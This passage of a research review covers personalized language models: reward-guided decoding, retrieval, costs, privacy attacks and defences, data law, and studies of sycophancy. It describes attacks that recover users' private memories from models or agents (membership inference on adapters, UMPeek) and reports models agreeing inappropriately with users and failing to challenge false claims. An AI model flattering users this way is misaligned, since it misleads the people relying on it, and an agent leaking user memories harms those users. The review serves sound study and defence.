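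Suppose the model gives "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.5 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.3, and the user's rewards for them are 0.2 and 1.0. With λ = 1, their scores are −0.49 and −0.20, so the response begins with "Sorry". With λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.59 and −0.70, so it begins with "Unfortunately", the word the model already rated more probable. Only the reward differs between users, so one language model can serve them all.

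The method's weakness is that it uses reward models to score unfinished responses, while most reward models are trained on complete ones. A reward model may correctly give a low score to a finished letter that is too cold, but fail to identify which first word would lead to such a letter.

### Accurate reward models, poor guidance

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more accurate reward model guides decoding better. They compared personalized methods, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL, with reward models shared by all users. On people outside the training set, they measured each method's reward accuracy, which is the usual test of the reward model by itself, and its policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score from guided decoding is higher for the preferred response.

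A reward model's accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of its guidance. On the TL;DR summaries, Kendall's tau between the two measures was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of methods that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.08 means that the more accurate reward model also gave better guidance in 54% of pairs, and a tau of 0.31 means 66%, compared with 50% by chance. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29.

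An accurate reward model can still make the language models it guides worse at ranking pairs. On TL;DR, a shared reward model predicted 73.7% of choices, but the policy it guided ranked only 59% to 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 65% for the same language models without guidance.

LoRe is the exception, with a reward accuracy of 82.6% on TL;DR and a policy accuracy of about 81% at all three model sizes, far above both the shared reward model and the unguided policy. PAL had a higher reward accuracy, 87.0%, but Rezk and colleagues couldn't use it to guide decoding. So a personalized reward model can work for real annotators, at least under favourable conditions. Here, each new user supplied 100 comparisons, the ten training users supplied about 2,100 each, and Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as simple matters of style.

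LoRe's success did not carry over to PRISM, where new users had about 15 comparisons each. A single shared reward model predicted 77.9% of choices, while the best personalized method, PReF, predicted 74.3%. These figures come from one test comparison for each of 139 people, so the two methods differ by only about five comparisons. On all the available test comparisons, the shared model scored 64.5% and PReF 62.7%. That gap is half as large, and 77.9% greatly overstates how predictable these people's choices are. LoRe scored 56.5% on the full test, which shows no sign of the formatting error that inflated its published results.

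Guidance changed the ranking of the methods again. VPL's reward accuracy in the small test was 9.6 points below the shared model's, but their policy accuracy was nearly the same, at 64% to 66% for VPL and 64.5% for the shared model. A developer who compared them by reward accuracy would have expected a large difference in policy accuracy.

### Comparing generated titles with real ones

Policy accuracy still concerns responses that someone else wrote. To test what a guided model writes itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. In each comparison, the preferred title is the real one and the rejected title belongs to a paper with a similar abstract. The model also writes its own title for the abstract, and ROUGE-1, the measure of shared words that LaMP uses, scores how closely it matches the real title.

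The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100 for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The last two columns show results without a reward model, where the prompt contains eight of the author's past comparisons, chosen either at random or by similarity to the new abstract.

| Parameters | No personalization | Guided by shared reward model | Guided by LoRe | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
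|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

At seven billion parameters, retrieved examples beat the best reward method by 2.9 points. The two smallest models did better with a reward model, probably because they are bad at learning from examples in the prompt. But LoRe and the shared reward model scored the same at every size, so any benefit from reward guidance did not come from personalization.

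Their reward accuracies differed widely, at 65.6% for LoRe and 85.0% for the shared model. Another shared model, which averages its reward over all the tokens, had the highest policy accuracy of any reward model tested at seven billion parameters, at 78.4%. But the titles generated with its guidance scored only 38.9, well below those of the unguided model. Across all methods, both kinds of accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1.

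This experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't use the same reward model to guide the text and to judge whether it has improved, as they often do. By that test, the shared reward model's titles beat the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point. A high score from the reward model doesn't mean that the author would write that title.

Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieval over personal reward models for any language model with at least three billion parameters. The evidence is good but covers a narrow range of model sizes. The reward models for Pref-LaMP had only half a billion parameters, and the largest language model had seven billion, which is small by current standards. Larger language models gained more from examples, so retrieval's advantage might grow with size, but a larger reward model might also guide generation better. A reward model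 designed to score single tokens had the same problems as the others, which suggests that judging unfinished text is not the only difficulty.

Paper titles are an unusual thing to personalize because the abstract largely determines them. A model that knows nothing about the author can often reject another paper's title because it doesn't fit the abstract, which may be why the shared reward model did so well. Random examples from the same author account for 2.0 of the 3.4 points that retrieval gained at seven billion parameters. Some of those 2.0 points could come from seeing what titles in general look like, but the experiment has no condition with another author's examples to check this. Like LaMP, the experiment tests imitation rather than values.

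### Learned methods that do better than retrieval

In other experiments, learned methods did better. LINEUP, for example, beat single-record retrieval on LaMP. *ProTTT* stores a user's memory as parameters, which gave better results than putting the full history into the prompt. Building this memory took 2.82 seconds per user, so building it for 100 million users would take one machine about nine years.

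*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compresses the whole history into a short learned prefix, a list of vectors that the model reads before the question. When the researchers kept only the 10 to 50 records that BM25 ranked most relevant before making the prefix, results got worse on both tasks they tried. The learned system could apparently give irrelevant records little weight without the filter, and the filter removed useful records that shared few words with the question.

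These methods replace retrieval, but *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds a learned step after it. The system puts retrieved records or a written profile into the prompt, generates 64 responses, and uses a small network, called a factorized ranking model, to pick one. The network scores each response using three lists of numbers that the language model has already computed, one each for the question, the profile and the response, rather than the text itself. It learns from responses labelled by how closely they match what the user wrote.

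To find the upper limit on improvement, the researchers compared each of the 64 responses with the user's own text and picked the closest match, which no real system can do. The best of four general reward models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement on any of the nine datasets. On two datasets, its pick was slightly worse than a single response. A ranking model with 30 million parameters achieved 12% to 66% of the possible improvement.

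Scoring all 64 responses took a tenth of a millisecond, compared with 2.4 seconds for a large reward model. Generating them took most of the time, at 0.65 seconds for short texts and about 11 seconds for long answers. The ranking model can also guide decoding, but it is used only when the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. A single guided response was usually about as good as the best of two to four candidates, but on news headlines it was worse than one unguided response.

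On three of the datasets, giving the ranking model another user's profile changed the result by at most 0.0008 on a ROUGE scale of 0 to 1. The same was true of VPL, LoRe and the other trained reward models in the comparison. The language model had the user's profile in its prompt when it wrote the candidates, so all of them already reflected it. The ranking model mostly picked the candidate closest to the kind of text users write. Its success is not an argument against retrieval, because nearly all of the personal information came from the profile in the prompt.

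### What a longer prompt costs

A service pays for the retrieved text at every request. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so adding 1,000 tokens of retrieved text to a request costs 0.8 cents. If 100 million users each sent ten messages a day, the added text would cost $8 million a day. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, which would reduce the daily total to $100,000. These are prices for outside developers, and a company that runs its own model pays only for the computing.

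Caching reduces the cost of sending the same text again. The provider keeps the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt begins identically. On Fable 5.2, reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, so the 1,000 tokens cost 0.02 cents, one fortieth of the normal price. The discount is smaller on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, where cached tokens cost 5% of the input price.

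On its rate card for the earlier 5.1 models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text to the cache for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. If Fable 5.2 has the same multiples, the 1,000 tokens would cost 1 cent in a user's first message and 0.02 cents in each quick follow-up. Five messages in quick succession would cost 1.08 cents instead of 4 cents, but caching would make the request more expensive for a user who asks only one question.

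This favours summaries over retrieved records, because a summary is the same at every request and can sit at the start of the prompt, while retrieved records change with the question. In Yoon and colleagues' test, the persona used 250 tokens and 20 retrieved items used 2,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, the cached persona costs 0.005 cents and the uncached items cost 1.6 cents, 320 times as much. For news categories, the additional spending raised accuracy by 4.5 points, which few services would pay for. For product ratings, it nearly halved the error.

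Generating many candidates costs much more than processing a long prompt. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a 300-token response costs 1.2 cents and 64 of them cost 77 cents.

### New users and old records

Retrieval needs no training for a new user. The user's first stored message is available for their second question, but before that there is nothing to retrieve. When there are only a few records, even the most similar one may have little in common with the new question.

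Ma and colleagues grouped test users by the length of their history. For tweets, the average ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts have in common, rose from 0.410 for people with fewer than ten past tweets to 0.446 for those with 50 to 99. For scholarly titles, it rose from 0.369 to 0.410 between the shortest and longest histories. The prompt included only three retrieved items in either case, so if a longer history helped, it did so by offering better matches. However, the groups contain different people, and those who write more may also be easier to imitate. News headlines showed the opposite trend, with the lowest scores for users who had 100 or more past items.

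Users with little history still received usable responses, because the system falls back on the language model's default behavior. Trained personal components don't always fall back this well. PLUS performed worse than a shared reward model for new PRISM users, so a service might be better off leaving out personal summaries until it has tested them on users with equally short histories.

A long history has the opposite problem, because some of it is no longer true. Suppose someone asked for six beef recipes two years ago and mentioned last week that they had stopped eating meat. When they ask for a dinner idea, the recipes may all score as more similar to the question than the remark. If the system retrieves only the top three records (k = 3), the prompt will then leave out the remark. The developer could halve a record's similarity score for every year of its age. A recipe that scored 0.8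 would drop to 0.2, and the recent remark, at 0.6, would come first. But the same rule would also push a nut allergy that the user mentioned once, two years ago, far down the ranking.

Summaries have a similar problem. If the system rewrites the summary after each conversation, one unusual week can erase the record of years of consistent behaviour, and if it only adds to the summary, contradictions accumulate. *DPPM* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by giving its learned memory two paths, one that gathers evidence and one that revises it in sequence. The combination worked on two benchmarks, with models of two to seven billion parameters. *FleetPilot* (2026) treats the relevance of a history as varying with the question as well as with time. This fits the example, since the old recipes would still be useful if the user were cooking for a friend who eats meat.

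There is little evidence on how often outdated records make answers worse for real people. Tests can easily miss the problem if they draw a user's history and test questions from the same period. A better test would build the profile only from records before a certain date, then measure how quickly its predictions become less accurate over the following months.

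## Privacy experiments on stored and learned preferences

A long user history helps a system personalize its answers, but it also reveals more about the user to anyone who obtains it. The risk depends on what a method stores and where.

| Method | Personal information | Where it sits | Who could extract it | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate group models | Members' comparisons and group membership | Database and the group's model | Staff, intruders, anyone with a copy of the model | Deleting the records and retraining the group's model |
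| Labels | The label and what the model has learned about it | Database and shared weights | Staff, intruders, anyone who can submit the label | Deleting the label and comparisons, and retraining the shared model |
| Private adapters | Patterns from the user's history, and usually the history itself | Server or phone | Anyone with a copy of the adapter | Deleting both, and retraining any shared part |
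| Factored reward model | User weights and the comparisons behind them | Database and shared scoring functions | Anyone with the weights and the scoring functions | Deleting both, and retraining the shared scores |
| Retrieved profiles | Messages, summaries and embeddings | Database, and the prompt at each request | Staff and intruders | Deleting every copy, including summaries and backups |

With any of these methods, people who see a user's personalized answers may also learn something from them.

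A service can quickly delete a user's profile or private adapter, but that user's data has often influenced shared parts of the system too. With OPPU, the adapter trained on everyone's data remains, and with Per-Pcs, pieces of a deleted user's adapter may still be in other users' adapters. If a system identifies users by random labels, deleting the record of whose label it was doesn't stop the shared weights from responding to the label.

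The sure way to remove someone's influence is to retrain the shared parameters without their data. A factored reward model with 32,768 of them takes little computing to retrain, so a developer could do it every week for everyone who had asked to be removed. Retraining a policy with billions of parameters takes far more computing, and the policy may have learned from that person indirectly, through the reward model.

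### Testing what an adapter was trained on

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. Models tend to predict their training texts better than new ones. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such attacks on adapters trained on 8,000 to 10,000 news articles, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. The attacker had copies of the adapter and the public model it was made for, but didn't know how the developer had trained the adapter.

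The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training text above a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 2 adapters trained for three passes over the data, the best attacks reached 0.765 on news, 0.721 on conversations and 0.775 on medical questions. Comparing the adapted model with the original helped, and without that comparison the best result on medical questions was 0.689. After ten passes, some attacks reached an AUC close to 1.

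This attack needs access to the model's internal numbers, so someone who can only chat with a service can't carry it out. An employee or a thief who copied the adapters could. The attacker may already know whose private adapter it is and want to find out whether that person wrote a particular message, such as one about an illness.

Ran and colleagues trained each adapter on thousands of items, so their figures don't show how much one user's adapter would reveal. It could reveal more, since memorization is easier when training on a few hundred messages. The adapters trained on 150 people's web histories were partly specific to their owners. Someone with a stolen adapter and several people's texts might therefore be able to identify its owner, although that experiment didn't test this.

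### Inferring memories from ordinary answers

A stored memory can affect an answer that never mentions it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 random subsets of 15 memories from one user profile, such as health conditions and financial events, and had it do routine tasks. The researchers trained a small model to predict from the resulting text whether a given memory had been in the prompt.

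The small model detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent, a difference of 0.319. A language model that looked for explicit mentions had a difference of only 0.058. The attacker sees only text, but must know which memory to look for and be able to practise on the same language model beforehand.

These error rates make the attack unreliable against one person. If 10% of users have a certain illness on record, the attack flags 6.4% of all users correctly and 28.7% wrongly, so fewer than one flag in five is right. With a stricter threshold, it detects 14% of memories at a 2.4% false alarm rate, and about two flags in five are right. Someone screening many people, such as an insurer, might still find the attack useful. The result comes from a single profile and a single language model.

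Telling the model to be discreet may not help. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to protect a secret number while doing unrelated tasks. They recovered about 5% of the digits from Claude Opus 4.6's answers when the instruction was brief, which is no better than guessing, but 64% when it was long and emphatic. They attribute this to the model avoiding the number so consistently that the avoidance reveals it.

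*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a different attacker, an outsider who deals with an AI agent acting for the user. The outsider can't see the user's account or records and may send only ordinary requests. The attack, UMPeek, looks for choices the agent makes that the request left open. If the agent suggests vegetarian restaurants when nobody mentioned diet, the user may be vegetarian. The attack repeats the request to check whether the choice persists, then switches to another task, such as ordering catering. It keeps a guess only if further choices support it and none contradicts it.

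Li and colleagues scored the guesses from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attack recovered every reference fact and added no false ones. With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619 across four benchmarks and three memory systems, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier attack. The choice of questions mattered. On a smaller, balanced set, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many questions scored 0.281.

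The researchers also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They used synthetic histories and, for each service, 20 facts they knew it had stored. With three requests, UMPeek averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative, although the confidence intervals overlapped on Google's service. These scores measure how exposed a fact is once a service has stored it, not how much of a real person's history an outsider could recover.

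Two defences that checked each answer separately left recovery at about 65% and 90% of the undefended level after 16 follow-ups. A third compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalization, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced recovery the most, to 0.187, but made the agent less useful. On one benchmark, the agent's task score was 0.48, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two defences. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the attacker learns from exactly the choices that personalization changed.

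### Whether a few numbers are safer than a profile

The eight weights that a factored reward model stores for each user take up 128 bits, compared with 16,000 for a written profile of 2,000 characters. A thief can read the profile at once, but needs the scoring functions, or a sample of users whose traits are known, to interpret the weights. The weights also can't contain a name, an address or the details of a divorce.

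Even so, 128 bits are more than enough to single out one person, since telling 100 million people apart takes only 27 bits. Rounding each weight to one of eight levels would leave 24 bits, or 16.8 million combinations, which is about six users per combination if spread evenly. In practice, most people would share their combination with many others, but someone with unusual tastes might have a unique one. To find a user's name, an attacker would need to match the weights to other data, such as weights from a second service that uses the same scoring functions and stores its customers' names.

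Weights could also reveal sensitive traits that nobody entered. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that a choice between two responses to a politically charged prompt can expose a person's beliefs or group membership. The clusters in the political survey that Sorensen and colleagues used largely separated liberals from conservatives, so even a person's cluster number would reveal a lot about their politics. The survey questions were openly political, but *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models could also identify people's politics from forum posts that weren't explicitly political. Combining the predictions from several posts substantially improved accuracy.

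That evidence concerns answers and text, not weights fitted to everyday choices between chatbot responses. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an attacker could infer politics, health or religion from such weights, or match them to a named person. A researcher could test the inference by fitting weights for people who have disclosed these traits and measuring how well the weights predict those traits.

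The result would probably depend on how well the weights predict a person's choices. For the real annotators in Community Alignment, personal weights didn't improve predictions at all, so they are unlikely to reveal an annotator's religion. If a better method finds weights that capture whether someone prefers religious or secular replies, those weights will be sensitive. Storing numbers instead of text also offers little protection against an attack like UMPeek, which needs only the agent's choices. This is an inference from how the attack works, since Li and colleagues tested memory systems that hold text or graphs.

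### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data. If δ is negligible, then after seeing the trained model the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% sure at ε = 1, and 99.97% sure at ε = 8.

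The usual method for private training caps how far each record can push the model's weights at each step, then adds random noise. In Ran and colleagues' tests, this brought every attack close to guessing, even at ε = 10, but training took 7 to 31 times as long and the models became noticeably worse at predicting new text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, added almost no training time. It lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

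Attacks work better when the attacker has more resources. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who could train a comparison model in the same way as the target and on similar data. The table shows the attacker's AUC against a model with one billion parameters, averaged over four datasets that resembled the model's original training text.

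| What the developer trained | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low-rank adapter | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All the model's weights | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The AUC for adapters at ε = 8 fell to 0.52 when the attacker had only the public base model for comparison. This may be why moderate noise looked sufficient in Ran and colleagues' tests. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that private fine-tuning did not sufficiently protect preference comparisons either. Attacks performed close to chance only when the developer generated synthetic comparisons from the real ones under differential privacy and trained on the synthetic comparisons instead.

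The noise added for privacy makes preference learning much less accurate. Jiang and colleagues applied the standard method to a three-billion-parameter model at a weak privacy setting (ε = 16). The model identified the preferred response 55% of the time, compared with 64% without privacy, so it lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Training also took six times as long.

Their alternative, PrivDPO, hides only which response the person chose. It randomly rescales each comparison's effect on training, and sometimes reverses it, so that the effect is correct on average. They report that it outperforms other private methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters. But PrivDPO assumes that the prompt and both responses are public, and chatbot users write their own prompts, which may reveal more than the choice does. The privacy guarantee also applies to each comparison separately,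 so if someone supplies 20 comparisons at ε = 1 each, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to ε = 20.

A developer can reduce the quality lost to privacy noise by adding the noise at only one stage. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, make only the reward model private and derive the policy from it, which gave better results than earlier private methods. Protecting the reward model matters even if it never leaves the company. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that each time a service uses a reward model to pick a response, the choice reveals a little about the people whose comparisons trained the model, and these leaks add up. It proposes adding noise to the scores before each pick.

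Differential privacy can protect what users contribute to shared weights, but it does not suit the part of a system that belongs to one user. If the guarantee covers everything a person contributed, any given result must be almost equally likely whatever that person's data contain. A private adapter or a set of user weights that met this condition at a small ε would therefore be useless for personalization. The personal part needs other safeguards, such as access controls, encryption and deletion.

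### Why noise costs small groups most

The amount of noise depends on how much one record could change the result, so small groups get as much noise as large ones. Suppose a developer counts how many members of each group prefer answer A and adds standard noise to each count at ε = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people. Noise of that size changes the reported share by 0.14 percentage points in a group of 10,000 but by 14 points in a group of 100, enough to make a minority look like a majority.

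The same happens when training a model. A large group's comparisons change the weights in a similar direction, and their combined effect outweighs the noise, while a small group's effect can be lost in it. The cap on each record's influence makes this worse. A model trained mainly on the majority predicts the minority's choices worst, and badly predicted records would change the weights most, so the cap reduces the minority's influence most. Group Robust Preference Optimization helps a badly served group by giving each of its comparisons more influence, which the cap prevents.

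Weakening the guarantee for small groups would reduce the noise, but their members are often the easiest to identify and the most harmed if identified. The privacy experiments above report averages, and researchers have not yet measured how much accuracy each group of chatbot users would lose.

### Keeping data on the device or removing names

In federated training, a server sends the shared model or adapter to users' devices. Each device trains it on local data and returns only the weight changes, which the server averages into a new version. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a variant, FDLoRA, in which each user has one adapter for personal knowledge and one for general knowledge, and only the general one leaves the device. The user's text stays on the device, but the weight changes can reveal some of it unless the system also adds noise or combines many users' changes before the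 server sees them.

The main drawback is the computation required on the device. Training an adapter on a phone is impractical, but any phone can easily fit eight user weights. A server could send several candidate responses with their shared scores, and the phone could apply the user's weights and display the highest-scoring one, so the server would never need the weights. But the service would have to generate every candidate, and it could still learn the user's tastes if the phone reported which one it picked.

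Keeping a written profile on the phone removes the central archive that a thief could copy. But if the language model runs on a server, the phone has to send the relevant part of the profile with each request. Outsiders can also still draw conclusions from what an agent does.

Another option is to drop user IDs from the training data. Kalra and colleagues tested the effect of this by training P3L with and without IDs. Leaving out IDs had a modest effect on predictions and a large effect on behaviour in easier versions of the robot kitchen task, which had two or three possible jobs instead of four.

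| Possible jobs | Choices predicted, with IDs | Choices predicted, without IDs | Wanted job done, with IDs | Wanted job done, without IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% |

In another task, reaching for one of four goals, the version without IDs predicted choices just as well but earned about 10% less reward. Nobody seems to have measured how much removing IDs lowers a language model's performance. Removing IDs also protects people less when they write their own prompts, which may contain names, places or medical details. Fitting a new user's weights still requires knowing which choices are theirs.

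### Legal duties on inferred traits and erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what a company infers about an identifiable person as well as what that person types. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, or data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that the prohibition covers data that reveal such a trait only indirectly. The data in that case included the name of an official's partner, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In 2023, the court added in case C-252/21 that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

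A profile containing the label "probably Catholic" therefore falls under Article 9 even if the guess is wrong. User weights are a harder case because a company might argue that they describe tastes in writing. But if someone can readily deduce religion from them, they are probably sensitive data too under the court's reasoning.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, for example when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. There are exceptions, such as for legal claims. The right to erasure clearly applies to a stored history, and to a summary, adapter or set of weights linked to the person. Under Article 12, the company normally has one month to respond to a request.

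Whether the GDPR applies to shared weights depends on whether they still contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain such data through queries. Attack experiments therefore provide evidence on whether a model is legally anonymous. According to the opinion, a regulator may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or the model itself. These rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including on the use of personal data for AI.

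California's Consumer Privacy Act also counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, beliefs or behaviour. Its right to deletion is narrower, covering only personal information that the company collected from the consumer. On that wording, a company might have to delete a user's messages but not the traits it inferred from them.

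## Experiments on agreement with the user and on echo chambers

Keeping a profile private doesn't stop the assistant itself from using it badly. An assistant that knows someone's opinions can repeat them back, and critics fear that personalized assistants will become echo chambers, in which people mostly hear what they already think. This fear combines three claims:

- An assistant agrees too readily with a user it knows.
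- The user's views become narrower or more extreme as a result.
- Society becomes more divided.

Researchers can test the claim about assistants by comparing answers written with and without a profile. They have to follow people over time to test the claim about users. The claim about society requires data on whole populations, because narrower views don't always mean deeper division. Suppose half of a population starts at 4 on a ten-point opinion scale and the other half at 6. If assistants push people further in the direction they already lean, to 3 and 7, the gap doubles. If a single assistant pulls everyone to 5, the range of opinion narrows and the gap disappears.

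### How much a profile increases agreement

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or disagreement. Users are often right, so a model's overall rate of agreement doesn't measure sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled the claim in each test message in advance, for example as false or contested. They counted a response as inappropriate agreement only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. An automated grader applied this rule, and its labels matched human judgments on 92% to 93% of the responses that people checked.

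The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement, each for one of 953 synthetic personas from an existing public dataset. Fourteen models answered them with different text placed before each message. The long conversations in the table had 32,000 tokens.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the persona | +6.97 points |
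| The profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A long conversation about maths and science, no profile | −1.45 points |
| A profile of a different persona | Little change |

Without any added text, the models agreed inappropriately with about 22% of the messages, so the matching profile raised the rate to about 29%. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. After the maths and science conversation, it added 3.87 points to the rate from the conversation alone. That conversation contained nothing about the persona, so the profile's distance from the question probably explains much of the decline.

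All 14 models moved in the same direction, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The way the user wrote affected agreement more than a profile did on average. With no profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14% of those in which the user seemed open to it. These figures don't estimate how often assistants flatter real users, since the personas are synthetic and the messages invite agreement.

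Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversation histories. Over two weeks, 38 US students each sent an average of 90 everyday queries to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers condensed each history into a memory profile, then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

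| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The increases with memory profiles are much larger than the 6.97 points that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer. Every student's profile was paired with the same ten conflicts, so most of each profile had little to do with the question. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction had more influence than the information about the user.

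Some of the change with full histories also does not depend on information about the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's result is the least reliable in the table because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' histories that made the model produce nonsense.

The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are evidence that a model can be given a user's profile without becoming noticeably more sycophantic. That doesn't make GPT-5.1 a good adviser on these conflicts, since 41% of its answers suggested no fault even without a profile.

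### Irrelevant details, repetition and missing options

Sycophancy is one form of over-personalization, which means using information about a user in ways that make the answer worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for sycophancy, irrelevant personal details, and near-identical answers to different questions. If a user who loves cooking asks about the difference between two internet protocols, for example, the answer shouldn't mention cooking. The benchmark's 1,700 questions draw on long dialogues involving 20 people.

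Adding a memory system lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the system. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model without memories can't bring up irrelevant ones. The sycophancy results are more informative. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to 39 with simple retrieval, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 62. Systems that built fuller profiles of the user generally did worse overall than simple retrieval.

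Hu and colleagues trace the problem to retrieval and the language model. The memory systems returned records even when they had stored nothing relevant. The models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question, though attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report even higher failure rates for 18 models. The median model failed 53% of the tests for memories leaking into unrelated topics and 98% of the tests for sycophancy. The tests were deliberately hard. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three responses failed. Under that rule, a model with a 25% chance of failing on each response would fail about 58% of the tests.

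The comparison between models is more useful than the failure rates themselves. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage (4%) and sycophancy (59%), but failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of tests. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of the helpful-memory tests, but 18% of the leakage tests and 88% of the sycophancy tests. Across all 18 models, good use of helpful memories was only weakly related to misuse of other memories, so developers may be able to reduce misuse while keeping most of the benefit.

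Wang and colleagues, who measured irrelevant personalization in 13 models, also tested whether a profile narrows the advice a user receives. They combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended questions and listed the options that would be useful to each persona. On average, responses included 81% of the useful options when the model had no profile and 43% when it had one. Which options the models left out depended partly on the persona's gender, age and physical health.

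Wang and colleagues found a much larger rise in sycophancy than Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. On their scale, where 100 means no sycophancy, adding a user profile lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 49 to 1. Their grader compared each answer with a generic one and penalized movement toward the user's preferences, so it may have penalized some tailoring that users would want. In another test, they reversed the preference stated in the profile, and 95% of the responses reversed too. That would be right for a restaurant recommendation, but not for the questions they meant to test, which call for a neutral answer.

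### Evidence that users' views narrow

There is much less evidence about the people who read these answers. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people searched for information more selectively when they used language models for political explanations. Sharma and colleagues called this a "generative echo chamber". Selective searching could narrow someone's views over time, but this finding doesn't show what people end up believing.

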